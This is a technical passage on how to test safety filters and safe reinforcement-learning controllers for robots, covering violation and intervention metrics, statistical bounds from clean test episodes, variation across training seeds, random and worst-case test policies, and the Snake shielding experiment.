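On a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward within a speed limit, their method and an earlier one, C-TRPO, both reached a safety probability of 1. The safe reward was 860 for their method and 4.2 for C-TRPO, which had hardly learned to hop. Their videos of other tasks show similar behaviour. A car that was meant to drive round a circle moved back and forth near the centre, where it rarely broke a limit and earned little reward.

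Safe reward combines safety and performance in one number, so a high return can make up for frequent violations. In a task where a car drives to goals among hazards, FOCOPS had a slightly higher safe reward than SB-TRPO (1.6 against 1.4), although only 27% of its episodes were free of violations, compared with 66% for SB-TRPO. Safe reward also misleads when returns are negative, as they can be when a robot moves away from its goal. An unsafe episode counts as 0, so it scores better than a safe episode with a negative return. On one navigation task, C-TRPO had an average return of −2.5 but a safe reward of −2.2, so its violations improved its score. Wagner and colleagues avoid the worst cases by requiring a positive safe reward before they name a method the safest, and a safety probability of at least 50% before they name it the best performer. Reporting both numbers is still clearer than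 relying on either one.

GS and colleagues combine the two differently, counting an episode as failed if the robot does not complete the task or if its cost exceeds the budget. In one navigation task, plain PPO never failed the task but exceeded the budget in 10.6% of episodes. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded the budget in only 2.0% but failed the task in 5.8%, for a combined failure rate of 7.8%. The combined rate depends on how the tester defines success. For example, a motionless robot passes if it only has to last until the end of the episode.

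### How much a filter changes

A test of a safety filter also has to measure how much the filter does. Write û for the action that the nominal policy proposes and u for the action that reaches the motors. Then

intervention rate = Σᵢ Σₜ 1[‖uᵢₜ − ûᵢₜ‖ > ε] / Σᵢ Tᵢ

total change in an episode = Σₜ ‖uₜ − ûₜ‖²

The tolerance ε is needed because a filter that computes its output numerically may return almost, but not exactly, the proposed action. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a tolerance in training, giving the filter a bonus whenever it changes the action by less than a set amount. A larger ε lowers the intervention rate of the same filter, so a study should state the ε it uses.

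In the car example from the first section, the two measures rank the two filters in opposite order. The switching filter brakes at 5 m/s² for 20 steps of 0.2 seconds, for a total change of 20 × 5², or 500. The projection filter starts earlier and intervenes on more steps, so its intervention rate is higher. But it always brakes at less than 5 m/s² and removes the same speed, so its total change is below 500.

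Permissiveness is the share of proposed actions that the filter passes unchanged. It equals one minus the intervention rate when both are measured over the same steps with the same tolerance. It becomes a separate measure when the tester gives the filter a fixed set of states and actions instead of running the robot, as Mootz and colleagues did with their pairs of maze scenes. The tester can then count harmless and dangerous actions separately, which is necessary because a permissiveness of 90% doesn't show whether the blocked 10% were the dangerous ones.

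Yin and colleagues tested filters on a cart-pole whose nominal policy was a classical controller with random noise added to its force. The average of the noise ranged from 0 to 8, and the largest permitted force was 10. When the average was 0 or 1, the unfiltered controller never broke a limit, so any change a filter made was unnecessary. When the cart had to follow a moving target without noise, a filter built from an ordinary neural network still made a total change of 30, compared with 0.0065 for their own filter. Both filters had a violation rate of zero, so that measure alone would not distinguish them.

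Filters can also increase violations. At an average noise of 5 in the same task, the controller was in violation for 68% of steps with a predictive filter that used a linear model of the cart-pole, compared with 23% without a filter.

### During training and after it

Violations during training matter mainly when a robot learns on a real machine. To measure how far a method exceeds its cost budget d while it learns, Tomilin and colleagues average the excess over training, from step a to step b:

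cumulative violation = 1/(d(b − a)) · ∫ₐᵇ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

Here C(t) is the average cost of an episode after t steps of training. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the budget by 50% on average. On a task where a humanoid has to run within a speed limit, all four safe methods in this comparison met the budget at the end of training. A table of final results would therefore not show that three of them had exceeded it earlier, P3O by more than the entire budget on average.

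This measure ignores violations within the budget, so a value of zero does not mean the robot stayed within its limits. For learning on a real machine, the number of training episodes with a violation is easier to interpret.

To measure safety after training, the tester should stop all learning and run new episodes under fixed conditions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises keeping these results separate from training curves. Wagner and colleagues say they are interested in the safety of the finished policy, but they average rewards and costs over the most recent 50 episodes during training. In those episodes the policy is still changing and choosing its actions partly at random, so the finished controller could be safer or less safe than the averages indicate.

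### What a clean test supports

Suppose a controller breaks a limit in an episode with unknown probability p, and the episodes are independent. The probability of n clean episodes is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p for which a clean test would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With any higher p, a clean test would be rarer than that. The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

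| Clean episodes, with no violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate per episode |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

It therefore takes about 3,000 clean episodes to support the claim that fewer than one episode in 1,000 contains a violation. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate. A controller with 100 clean episodes may be perfectly safe, but 100 episodes are too few to distinguish it from one that fails in 3% of episodes.

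Other intervals give slightly different numbers. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error on each side. Its lower bound on the success rate is 83.2%, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8% instead of 14%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a common approximation, and gets a lower bound of 72% for 10 successes in 10 trials. A study should state which interval it uses.

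Yin and colleagues ran 100 episodes of 300 steps at each noise level on the cart-pole, and their filter had no violations. This supports only a violation rate below about 3% of episodes at each level, though they call it an empirical 100% safety guarantee. Their paper also derives a formal certificate, but it covers linear systems, and the simulated cart-pole is nonlinear. Putting the 30,000 steps into the formula as n gives a bound of 0.01% of steps, but that bound is not valid because successive steps are not independent. A controller that was outside its limits throughout 3% of its episodes would be in violation for 3% of steps, 300 times that bound, and would still have about a 5% chance of passing the test without a violation.

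If one failure occurs in n episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 episodes instead of the 3,000 needed with no failures. The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance or use a method designed for early stopping. The bound is meaningless if the tester restarts the count after each failure until 3,000 episodes pass without one, or tries many thresholds and keeps the best.

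For any number of failures k, the Clopper–Pearson method finds the p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% probability. GS and colleagues use this method because the familiar formula, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable near 0% and 100%. With no failures, that formula gives an interval of zero width, which would imply perfect safety after even ten episodes.

Their own tests used 10,000 episodes per controller and setting. A controller passed if the upper bound on its combined failure rate was at most 5%, with 90% overall confidence after correcting for testing several noise settings. In a car navigation task, TRPO (a relative of PPO) with a Lagrange multiplier failed in 4.6% of episodes but did not pass because its upper bound was 5.1%.

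The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. In another navigation task, a controller trained with the same method failed in 2.9% of episodes, which was low enough to pass. When GS and colleagues added random noise to its sensors and actions, at an intensity of 10% of their range, it failed in 68% of episodes, a weakness that more noise-free episodes would not have revealed.

Small chances of error add up over an episode, as the first section explained, which is a problem for guarantees that cover single steps. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a case with 1,000 steps and two barrier functions, each with a safety margin for errors in the learned model. To keep the chance of any error exceeding its margin below 2% over the episode, a simple bound allows each of the 2,000 checks a chance of only 0.001%. The 2,000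 examples available for setting the margins can only resolve chances down to about 0.05%, which is 50 times too coarse. The paper notes that the simple bound is loose, so the true requirement may be milder.

### Guidance written for success rates

Most recent statistical advice on robot tests concerns success rates, which are usually far from both 0% and 100%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, reports that 10 episodes of a task give a margin of error of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about a single task, which reduces the margin to about ±10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives the same number for trials on real robots. Comparing two policies takes more trials, and *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% requires about 356 independent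 trials of each policy.

A percentage is hard to interpret without the number of trials. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), policy A succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and policy B in 11 of 17. The gap is nearly 19 points, but there is an 11% probability that B is better. The same percentages from many more trials would leave little doubt that A is better.

Running 100 episodes is reasonable advice for telling a mediocre policy from a good one, but it is far too few for measuring rare failures. A policy with no violations in 100 episodes could still have a violation rate of 3%, and few people would accept a robot that hits someone in 3% of its runs.

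Sequential tests can reduce the number of episodes needed by checking results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is sufficient, while controlling the chance of a false conclusion. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends them to graded scores, such as how far the robot got with its task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison that needed 80 trials with a pass-or-fail score and 18 with a continuous one. A safety test could similarly record the smallest distance to the limit in each episode. That would help compare two controllers, but it would not by itself bound the probability of crossing the limit.

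### Several trained controllers

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also points out that the strength of a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects are tested, however often the robot handles each one. Similarly, the strength of a claim about a training method depends on how many controllers the team trained. Learning starts from random network weights and explores at random, so the same code with a different seed produces a different controller.

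Suppose eight out of ten training runs produce a controller that never fails, and the other two produce one that fails in half of its episodes. The method's average failure rate is 10%. A team that trains one controller and tests it for 10,000 episodes has an 80% chance of seeing no failures and reporting an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the controller they tested, but it doesn't limit how often the next controller they train will fail.

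With S trained controllers and n test episodes for each, the variance of the average result is

σ_b²/S + σ_w²/(S·n)

where σ_b is the spread of the true rates between controllers and σ_w is the spread between episodes of one controller. More episodes reduce only the term with σ_w. If S is 1, the variation between controllers remains in full, and the test gives no way to estimate it. GS and colleagues trained one controller per method and task. That is enough for their purpose, which is deciding whether to accept a particular controller from a supplier, but it cannot show which training method is safer.

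Safety can vary greatly between training seeds. In the hopping task of Wagner and colleagues, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a safety probability of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5 over five seeds. Three perfectly safe controllers and two that broke the limit in every episode would give the same figures. The average alone doesn't show that the method might produce such different controllers.

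The bound for clean episodes also applies to training seeds. If five out of five training runs produce a safe controller, up to 45% of future runs could still produce an unsafe one. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained 50 seeds of each variant of its method. For variants where all 50 succeeded, the 95% interval for a new seed's chance of success was 92.9% to 100%.

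Advice on the number of seeds differs widely. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their methods with 20 seeds on eight tasks and measured how the 95% interval narrowed as they added seeds. On average, the interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side of it with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and narrowed only slowly after that. They settled on ten seeds. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarks in reinforcement learning, recommends at least 100 per method and task. It found that with fewer seeds, intervals computed by the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, missed the true value too often.

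A narrow interval is therefore not necessarily reliable. Tomilin and colleagues saw this on two tasks, where the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of video-game benchmarks by Agarwal and colleagues, in which comparing average scores from five runs would make a useless change look like an improvement about half of the time. Many teams cannot run a hundred seeds, but five or ten can still show that a method sometimes fails badly, provided the paper prints the result for each seed.

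Papers should also say what the number after the "±" means. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that a standard deviation σ measures how much individual runs differ, while a confidence interval, roughly the mean ± 1.96σ/√S for S runs, measures how uncertain the mean is. For the hopping result of 0.6 ± 0.5, with σ = 0.5 and S = 5, the formula gives an interval from 0.16 to 1.04. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the formula is a poor fit for five results that may all lie at the extremes. Listing the five values would be more informative.

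The interquartile mean is unsuitable for measuring safety because it discards the best and worst quarters of runs before averaging, and the unsafe controllers are in the worst quarter. *Physical AI* lists this popular measure among the robust ways to summarise runs, and it gives a steadier picture of typical performance when results are noisy. For safety-critical tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends also reporting the worst case and the conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst results. With 1,000 episodes and a 95% cut-off, that is the average cost of the 50 worst episodes.

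Comparisons are more precise when the methods being compared use the same random choices. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, every variant runs with the same 50 random seeds, and the analysis averages the differences between matching seeds. A filter test can do the same by running each starting state and disturbance once with the filter and once without it.

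## What do random and fixed policies show about a safety filter?

Comparing runs with and without a filter shows what the filter changes, but the result depends on the nominal policy. If that policy would stay within the limits on its own, the filter has nothing to prevent. Researchers therefore also test filters with policies that nobody would use for the task, such as random actions, a constant push, or a good controller with a deliberate error. These policies take the robot into states that a well-trained policy avoids. They also test the main claim made for a filter, that it keeps the robot safe under any nominal policy.

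### Filter off, filter on and fallback alone

A full comparison uses three sets of episodes with the same starting states and disturbances. In the first, the nominal policy controls the robot without the filter. In the second, it controls the robot with the filter. In the third, the fallback chooses every action. The tester records violations and task performance in all three sets, and the intervention rate in the second.

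Suppose a policy breaks a limit in 80% of episodes without the filter and in 1% with it. The filter intervenes on 10% of steps, and the fallback alone is safe but never completes the task. These results are good evidence for the filter, because it prevents nearly all the violations and still leaves the nominal policy in control on 90% of steps.

If the policy never breaks a limit, even without the filter, the test provides no evidence of protection. It can still show how much the filter disturbs a policy that needs no help. Under a hard constraint, such disturbance is a fault. Under a limit on the probability of failure, some of it is unavoidable, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove. (An MDP is a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for each action.)

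The proof uses a small example. Suppose a robot enters room A or room B with equal probability, and each room offers one safe action and one that always ends in failure. The permitted probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the robot is in one room, the filter has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. If the filter allows the dangerous action in both rooms, it allows the policy that always fails, but if it blocks the action in either room, it changes a policy that was within the limit.

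When a filter intervenes at nearly every step, it has in effect replaced the nominal policy with the fallback. The filtered robot is then as safe as the fallback, and runs with the fallback alone should look almost the same. A high intervention rate can mean that the filter is too strict or that the policy keeps pushing the robot towards the limit. Running the same filter with a policy known to be safe helps to separate these explanations, because a filter that is too strict will interrupt that policy as well.

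The fallback runs also help explain failures. If the filtered robot breaks a limit but the fallback alone doesn't, the filter probably switched too late for the fallback to recover. If the fallback fails even from ordinary starting states, intervening earlier is unlikely to help.

### A control for the timing of interventions

None of these runs shows whether the filter intervenes at the right moments. A fallback that brakes or balances may make a robot safer whenever it takes over, so a filter with a meaningless safety function could still reduce violations. Another control could test for this by handing over to the fallback as often as the filter does, but at random times. This control is a proposal, not an established method.

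The simplest random policy switches to the fallback at each step with a probability equal to the filter's intervention rate. But real interventions tend to come in runs, and twenty braking steps in a row have a different effect from twenty scattered ones. A better policy takes the steps at which the filter intervened in one episode and applies the fallback at the same steps in another, randomly chosen episode. This keeps the number and grouping of interventions and removes only their connection to the robot's state.

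Suppose the car from the first section travels at 20 m/s and starts at a random distance between 60 and 160 m from the wall. The switching filter brakes at the last safe moment and always stops the car in time. In the control, the car brakes at the time the filter braked in another episode. If the car started further from the wall in that episode, this is usually too late. Nearly half of the control episodes end in a crash, compared with none for the filter, so the timing of the interventions matters.

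If every episode started at the same distance, the control would be exactly as safe as the filter. A timer could then replace the filter, and the test would not show that the safety function was useful. The control may also do well because the fallback is strong. On the cart-pole, a good balancing controller may keep the pole up even when it acts on a random half of the steps.

### Is the task hard?

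Before testing a filter, it helps to know how well very simple policies do without one. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, measured this on five classic control tasks in OpenAI's Gym. They gave small neural networks random weights and let them control the tasks without any training. They tried 10,000 networks of each of three sizes, with 20 episodes per network.

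A controller solves Gym's CartPole-v0 if it keeps the pole up for an average of more than 195 of 200 steps. More than 3% of the simplest networks did so with randomly guessed weights, so it takes about 33 guesses on average to find a working controller. These networks have only eight weights and calculate one weighted sum of the four state variables for each of the two possible pushes. Oller and colleagues concluded that the task is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated learning methods.

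The other tasks were harder. On Pendulum, where a motor has to swing up a rod and hold it there, the best network scored about −635, far short of the required −140. On one version of MountainCar, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, the simplest networks never scored above zero, but the best network with two hidden layers scored 96, above the required 90. The paper also lists the other version of MountainCar as solvable by simple networks, although the best average score it reports is −120, short of the required −110.

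A network with random weights is a fixed policy, because it responds to the same state in the same way every time. A random policy ignores the state and soon drops the pole. Random networks could be useful for testing filters because they provide a large and varied supply of nominal policies and take almost no compute to generate. Of 100 such networks on CartPole-v0, about three would keep the pole up unaided, and a tester could check that the filter doesn't intervene with them. Many others succeed from some starting states and fail from others, so they would show whether the filter can distinguish between those states.

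Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, made a related point about simulated walking robots. Their method does learn, and only its search is random. It starts with a linear policy, whose actions are weighted sums of the measurements, and picks a random change δ to the weights. It runs one episode with δ added and one with δ subtracted, and compares the total rewards r₊ and r₋. After trying N such changes, it updates the weights θ by

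θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

where α sets the size of the update. With a few refinements, such as rescaling the measurements, this simple method needed about as little data as the best methods of its time, or less. Some of its linear policies for a simulated humanoid earned average rewards above 11,500, the highest then reported.

These comparisons are old, but their lesson still applies to filter tests. The humanoid task gave 5 points for every step without a fall, so a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps scored almost 5,000 points, well above the 2,500 that an earlier study had set as the threshold for success. A filter that kept the robot standing still would have passed that threshold with a perfect safety record.

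Mania and colleagues also ran their method with 100 seeds per task. It learned to walk or swim on about 70% of seeds for most robots, but on only 20% for a two-legged walker. A tester who takes a nominal policy from a single training run may therefore get a capable policy or a poor one, and the two would test the filter differently.

### Swapping the policy behind one filter

Sue and colleagues trained a safety filter alongside a task policy, then tested whether it also worked with other policies. Their first simulated system was a double integrator, a point mass that accelerates along a line. Its goal was at 1.8 m and its limit at 2 m, so a policy that reached the goal and stayed there was already safe. They acknowledged that this task "does not fully demonstrate our safety filter's impact" and added a harder one.

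The harder task uses a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves forward at a constant speed and can only steer. The car has to stay inside a square with sides of 4 m and outside a circle of radius 1 m in the middle. The goal is near one corner, and the shortest route to it passes through the circle, so heading straight for the goal would break the limits.

In the paper, only 1.7% of the task policy's episodes were safe without the filter. With the filter, at a threshold chosen from a parameter sweep, every episode was safe in ten runs with different seeds. The average return fell from 46.4 to 7.1. A policy trained with a large penalty for entering the forbidden area was also safe in every episode, but its return was −2.1. In this test, the filter prevented violations and left the car able to do part of its task.

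The results for the other policies are harder to interpret because the table doesn't give their safety rates without the filter or how often the filter intervened. With the filter on, a random policy was safe in every episode, as were policies trained with two standard methods, DDPG and TD3. A policy trained with PPO was safe in 98.8% of episodes. Without the filter, the random policy may have been very dangerous or already fairly safe. The filter may also have replaced nearly all of its actions, in which case the result would mostly reflect how safe the fallback is.

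The random policy was probably dangerous. At the stated speed of 1.2 m/s, a car driving straight leaves the square in less than five seconds, even along the diagonal. Random steering commands partly cancel out, so the car would turn only gradually and probably leave before long. This depends on how sharply it can turn and how long an episode lasts. A run with the filter off would have shown whether the car leaves the square.

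Sue and colleagues attribute the failures with PPO to chance, since both PPO and the filter's fallback draw their actions from a probability distribution. This can't be the whole explanation, because a random policy relies even more on chance and had no failures. PPO may have been harder to protect because its actions vary randomly but also push consistently towards the goal. The difference may also be due to chance variation in training. The failure rate averaged 1.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points between runs, which suggests that a few of the ten runs produced most of the failures.

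The same study tested the filter on a real soft robotic limb, using a scripted 33-second sequence of commands that moved the limb roughly in a diamond. The filter kept the limb's bending angle below the required 30°, but only with very conservative settings. A script proposes the same actions with the filter on or off, so any difference between the two runs comes from the filter or from random disturbances. This is an advantage over a learned policy, which reacts to each intervention by proposing something different at the next step, so its proposals with the filter on soon differ from those with it off.

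### Greedy, timid and random policies

Heck and colleagues report both the filtered and the unfiltered results. They test shields, the name for safety filters in research on discrete models, on four such models: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out, and two grids on which a drone makes deliveries. They test each shield with three nominal policies. The greedy policy maximises the reward and ignores safety, the timid policy has learned from modified rewards to prefer safe choices, and the random policy picks uniformly among the available actions.

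Without a shield, the three policies have these probabilities of failure:

| Model | Greedy | Timid | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.733 |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.131 |
| Drone delivery, smaller grid | 0.240 | 0.014 | 0.962 |
| Drone delivery, larger grid | 0.912 | 0.016 | 1.000 |

The random policy is the most dangerous of the three in the corridor and on both drone grids. In power management it is much safer than the greedy policy, which takes risks systematically because risky actions earn more reward.

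One of the tested shields blocks an action only if it raises the lowest achievable probability of failure by more than a set amount. Many small increases can each pass this check and still add up to a large risk. In the power-management model, the shield allowed every action of all three policies, so the probability of failure stayed at 0.131 for the random policy and 0.479 for the greedy policy. If the permitted probability is 0.2, the shield would pass a test with only the random and timid policies despite blocking nothing, because only the greedy policy exceeds that limit.

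The reverse happened on the smaller drone grid, where the permitted probability of failure was 0.01. The same kind of shield reduced the greedy policy's probability of failure from 0.240 to 0.001, within the limit. With the random policy, the shielded probability was 0.052, about five times the limit. Testing only the greedy policy would have missed this failure, and neither policy can reliably substitute for the other.

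The classical shield, which allows only the safest actions in each state, reduced the probability of failure to zero in every case. In the corridor it allowed only 2% of the greedy policy's actions, so the shield determined nearly every action. In power management it allowed 98% of the timid policy's actions and still eliminated its 6.3% risk of failure. Because the failure probability after filtering is the same in both cases, only the share of allowed actions shows how much the shield intervened.

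Most of these probabilities come from exact calculation instead of simulated episodes, so they have no sampling error. This is possible because the models are discrete, with finite numbers of states and actions, and the shield has access to the probability of every transition. The results can't carry over directly to a robot with continuous motion. On a grid, a single random action can move a drone into a dangerous neighbouring cell, but a robot with mass needs a sustained push to get far, which random actions rarely provide.

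### Why random actions can be a weak test

Consider a 1 kg cart that receives a push of 10 N to the left or right every 20 ms, with no pole attached and no friction. Each push changes its velocity by 0.2 m/s. If the direction is random, most pushes cancel out. Because the pushes are independent, the variances of their effects add up, and the standard deviation of the cart's position after a time T is approximately

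(F/m) · √(Δt · T³/3)

where F is the force, m the mass and Δt the time between pushes. After one second, this comes to about 0.8 m. A constant push in one direction moves the cart (F/m) · T²/2, or 5 m.

Dividing one expression by the other gives 2/√(3n), where n is the number of pushes, so the random policy becomes weaker as the controller runs faster. With a push every 5 ms, the spread after one second is only 0.4 m. With a push every 20 ms, it is about 0.5 m if the force is drawn uniformly from −10 to 10 N rather than always applied at full strength. Two studies can therefore both report a test with "random actions" even though one test is much more demanding than the other.

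Other simple policies push the cart further:

| Nominal policy, with a force of 10 N | Position of the cart after one second |
|---|---|
| Random direction every 20 ms | Typically within 0.8 m of the start |
| Random direction, held for 0.2 s at a time | Typically within 2.6 m of the start |
| To the right with 75% probability, every 20 ms | 2.5 m to the right, give or take 0.7 m |
| Constant push to the right | 5 m to the right |

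Holding each random action for several steps correlates the actions in time, which keeps the variety of a random policy but produces much larger movements. A bias towards one side has a similar effect because the forces don't average to zero. The constant push would move the cart past the 2.4 m position limit after 0.7 seconds, while the fully random policy would usually take two seconds or more. In a test with short episodes, the random policy could therefore appear safe without any filter.

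A constant push also has weaknesses. It approaches the limit from only one side, so a tester should run it in both directions. If the starting state is fixed and there are no disturbances, every episode is identical. A hundred episodes then contain no more information than one, and the statistical bounds in the previous section don't apply.

Adding the pole changes which limit these policies test. If the cart starts at rest with the pole upright, a constant push of 10 N tips the pole past 12° in about 0.17 seconds, before the cart has moved 15 cm. Random pushes typically take about 0.3 seconds. Both policies therefore test the angle limit severely, but without a filter, neither moves the cart near the end of the track. To test the position limit, the nominal policy has to keep the pole up while the cart drifts.

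### A good controller with biased noise

One such policy is the noisy classical controller from Yin and colleagues' cart-pole test, described in the previous section. It is a linear quadratic regulator, which computes the force as a fixed weighted sum of the four state variables. The cart must stay within 2 m of the centre and the pole within 0.5 radians (29°) of upright.

The average of the noise matters because the controller can't remove a constant error. The cart can come to rest only where the controller's pull towards the centre cancels the extra force. If the pull is k newtons per metre and the average extra force is b newtons, the resting point is b/k metres from the centre. A large enough average force therefore moves the cart beyond the limit while the pole stays upright.

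In the balancing task, these were the violation rates per step:

| Average noise | No filter | Predictive filter | Ordinary neural network | Yin and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 85.3% | Failed | 9.6% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the filters differ only in how much they interfere. With an average noise of 1, the total change to the force was 0.002 for the predictive filter, 0.15 for Yin and colleagues' filter and 10.5 for the neural network. With an average of 8, however, the predictive filter's solver found no action that satisfied its constraints, and the filter stopped working. A tester who used only gentle policies would have missed this failure and preferred the predictive filter.

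The unfiltered rates also show how abruptly a test can change from too easy to very hard. When the cart had to follow a moving target, the unfiltered controller was in violation for 0% of steps with an average noise of 1, 23% with 5 and 97% with 8. Testing only one noise level could have produced almost any rate in that range, so testing several was sensible. However, all the averages were zero or positive, so the bias always pushed the cart in the same direction. Repeating the test with negative averages would show whether the filters protect the other end of the track equally well.

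Yin and colleagues also tried a fixed policy on a simulated system of four connected water tanks. The policy, which takes one line to write, applies a constant input until a set time and then switches to zero, regardless of the water levels. Without a filter, it never broke a limit at 30% of the permitted input for 30 steps, but at full input for 50 steps it was in violation 93.6% of the time. That made the full-input test the hardest test of the filters on this system, since the noisy classical controller reached only 49.1% at its highest noise level. With each of the three filters, the violation rate was zero in both fixed-policy tests, but only the full-input test had violations to prevent.

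### Worst-case policies

Random and fixed policies are a small sample of the possible policies, so a filter that protects against all of them may still fail against another. The worst-case policy for a given filter chooses, from the actions the filter allows, the one most likely to lead eventually to a violation. For a cart with no pole and no filter, this policy is a constant push. With a filter, it can be something no tester would think of, such as a slow approach to the limit through a region where the safety function scores states too highly.

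In a discrete model, a computer can find the worst case exactly. For a shield whose decisions depend only on the current state, let V(s) be the highest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state s with the actions the shield allows. Then V is 1 in failure states, and elsewhere

V(s) = max over allowed actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. If V at the starting state is within the permitted probability, no policy that uses only allowed actions can exceed it. Heck and colleagues verify their shields with a version of this calculation that also takes account of past states and choices. It makes separate tests with greedy, timid and random policies unnecessary for safety, although such tests are still needed to measure how much a shield interferes.

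For robots with linear equations of motion, the certificate of Yin and colleagues does a similar job. It covers every state in a chosen safe set and every action that a nominal policy could propose. The worst case is the combination of state and action that takes the filtered robot furthest outside the set in one step. If the robot stays inside even then, it will stay inside at every later step, whatever the policy. The exact worst case is hard to compute, so the method computes a bound on it instead. An unfavourable bound therefore doesn't prove that the filter is unsafe.

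For most simulated robots, neither calculation is feasible, and the tester has to train an adversary. The adversary could be a reinforcement learner that controls the nominal policy and is rewarded when the filtered robot breaks a limit. Li and colleagues trained a similar opponent to push the cart in their cart-pole tests. If the adversary succeeds, it has found a weakness in the filter, though possibly one that no ordinary policy would reach. If it fails, the filter may be sound or the adversary may have learned badly. Repeating the training with the filter off helps to distinguish these cases, because an adversary that can't make an unprotected robot break its limits is too weak to test a filter.

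## Does the safety come from the filter or from the learned policy?

A policy trained with a safety filter can pass every test with the filter on and still be dangerous without it. It may have learned to stay away from the safety limits, so that the filter rarely intervenes, or it may head straight for them, with the filter stopping it every time. The violation rate can be the same in both cases. A low intervention rate suggests that the policy avoids the limits by itself, but measuring how much the policy and the filter each contribute to safety requires experiments that change one and keep everything else the same.

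### What a policy learns behind a filter

When a filter is in place, the learner's proposed action û affects its reward only through the action u that reaches the motors. For example, when the car from the first section is 45 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the projection filter turns a proposal to hold speed into braking at 3.75 m/s². It turns proposals to brake at 1 or 3 m/s² into the same command. All three proposals earn the same reward and lead to the same next state, so the reward does not favor the cautious ones. If arriving early earns more, the best policy for the training objective may be to always propose full speed and rely on the filter, because the filter then brakes no more than its condition requires.

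*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem. An unfiltered learner discovers that an action is dangerous by taking it and losing reward. A shield, or filter, blocks the action before the learner can lose reward, so the action can look harmless to the learner.

Whether the policy itself learns to be safe depends largely on which action the training program stores when the filter makes a correction. If it stores the action that the filter applied, the learner never updates its estimate for the rejected action. If it stores the proposed action, the learner credits the rejected action with the safe outcome of its replacement. Neither record marks the proposal as dangerous, but a penalty can. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, store the proposed action and subtract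 the size of the correction, ‖u − û‖, from the reward. *FAITH*, the filter for robots with many joints, also trains its task policy on the proposed actions, but omits the penalty so that safety and task performance don't conflict during training.

Studies also differ in when the filter is on. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, distinguish pre-shielding, where the shield limits the learner's choices from the start of training, from post-shielding, where it corrects a finished policy. They found that pre-shielding worked better. A policy trained without a shield is optimized for conditions in which its chosen actions are always carried out, so it performs less well when a shield overrides some of them at deployment. This finding is about how well a controller performs with a shield, and doesn't show that the policy has learned what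 is dangerous.

### Removing the filter after training

The most direct test is to train policies with and without a filter and then run each of them both ways. Könighofer and colleagues did this in 2022 with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a collision over the next steps and blocked any corridor where the risk exceeded a threshold. Some agents also lost 100 points for every blocked action. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield set to a 1% threshold and 1,000 without one:

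| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield at 1%, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Shield at 1%, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Shield at 50%, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. Without the shield, the order was reversed. When the shield was removed, the agent that had trained without one had 43 fewer wins, while the agent that had trained with a shield but no penalty had 208 fewer. Adding a penalty narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalty came too early to be instructive, since it punished choices that could lead to a collision later rather than the move that caused the crash.

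With the shield on, the four agents were nearly equal, and chance could explain most of the differences. Wins are an imperfect measure of safety because a snake can also lose by eating too slowly, which was the only way it lost with the shield on. The team didn't report how many times it trained each agent, so luck in training may account for part of the gaps in the middle column.

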